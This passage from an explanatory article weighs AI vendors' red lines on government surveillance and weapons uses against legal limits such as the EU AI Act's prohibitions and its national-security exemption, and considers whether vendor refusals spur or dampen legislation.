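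OpenAI accepts much of this criticism. It says it is neither elected nor an oversight body, and that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone." It also supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the meantime, it plans to build a kind of case law from its decisions about government customers. It has promised to share those precedents within the company, but they will do little to support a public norm unless it also publishes them.

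### Why a law can reach a self-hosted model

An agency can avoid Anthropic's rules by downloading a Qwen model, but a law that forbids the programme still applies, whichever model the agency runs.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited a short list of practices, including certain kinds of social scoring, predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile, and building face recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The prohibitions apply to organisations that use these systems as well as to those that sell them, and free and open-source systems aren't exempt. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever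 is higher, but each country decides how far its own public bodies can be fined.

The list leaves out a lot of surveillance. It forbids systems that infer people's political opinions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices. S2T's method sorts people by their politics using the text they post, so this ban would not cover it, although European data protection law might.

The Act has a larger gap for national security. It doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor runs them, though it does apply if the police use the same system for ordinary law enforcement. A European intelligence agency's monitoring system or an army's autonomous drone would fall outside the Act, and Anthropic's two red lines concern these uses. A vendor's red line could therefore still restrict uses in Europe that the Act doesn't,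 at least for work that needs the vendor's model.

Governments can also break or reinterpret laws in secret. The NSA believed, or at least argued, that its telephone records programme was legal. As with a norm, someone had to reveal the programme before the public could do anything about it. In 2015, two years after the leaks, Congress ended the collection itself, which no vendor could have done.

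Patel worries that broad rules for AI companies, written in vague terms such as "threats to national security," would let officials punish a company whose model refuses to help with surveillance. He prefers bans on specific harmful uses, along with laws that restrict what the government may do with AI. Laws that restrict the government give officials no extra power over vendors.

### When a refusal backfires

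Gantt worries most that people who believe a company is protecting them will have less reason to demand a law. He points out that Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978 after the Senate's Church Committee exposed domestic spying by the FBI and CIA.

The events of 2025 and 2026 partly support him. Few people discussed Anthropic's restrictions while the Pentagon accepted them, and the bills came after the Pentagon rejected them. So the danger of complacency comes mainly from red lines that the customer accepts quietly. An open refusal that ends in a public fight seems to have the opposite effect, at least for a while. The greater risk now probably comes from OpenAI's agreement. The company says it is "confident" that the Pentagon can't use its models for mass surveillance, and a legislator who believes this may see less need for a strict law.

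A refusal can also move work to a vendor with fewer limits, as George's colleague warned. OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. If OpenAI's classifiers work as described, it can now check some of the Pentagon's activity more easily than Anthropic could. But any work that moved from Claude to Google's models probably has weaker protection, given the terms Google accepted.

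This drawback grows with the amount of other work the vendor loses. Anthropic refused only two uses, but the government responded by removing Claude from everything, including intelligence analysis and planning, where a cautious vendor might have prevented some mistakes. A vendor can't limit the customer's response to the uses it refused. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business, which may also discourage other companies from refusing and make it the norm for vendors to agree to whatever the government asks.
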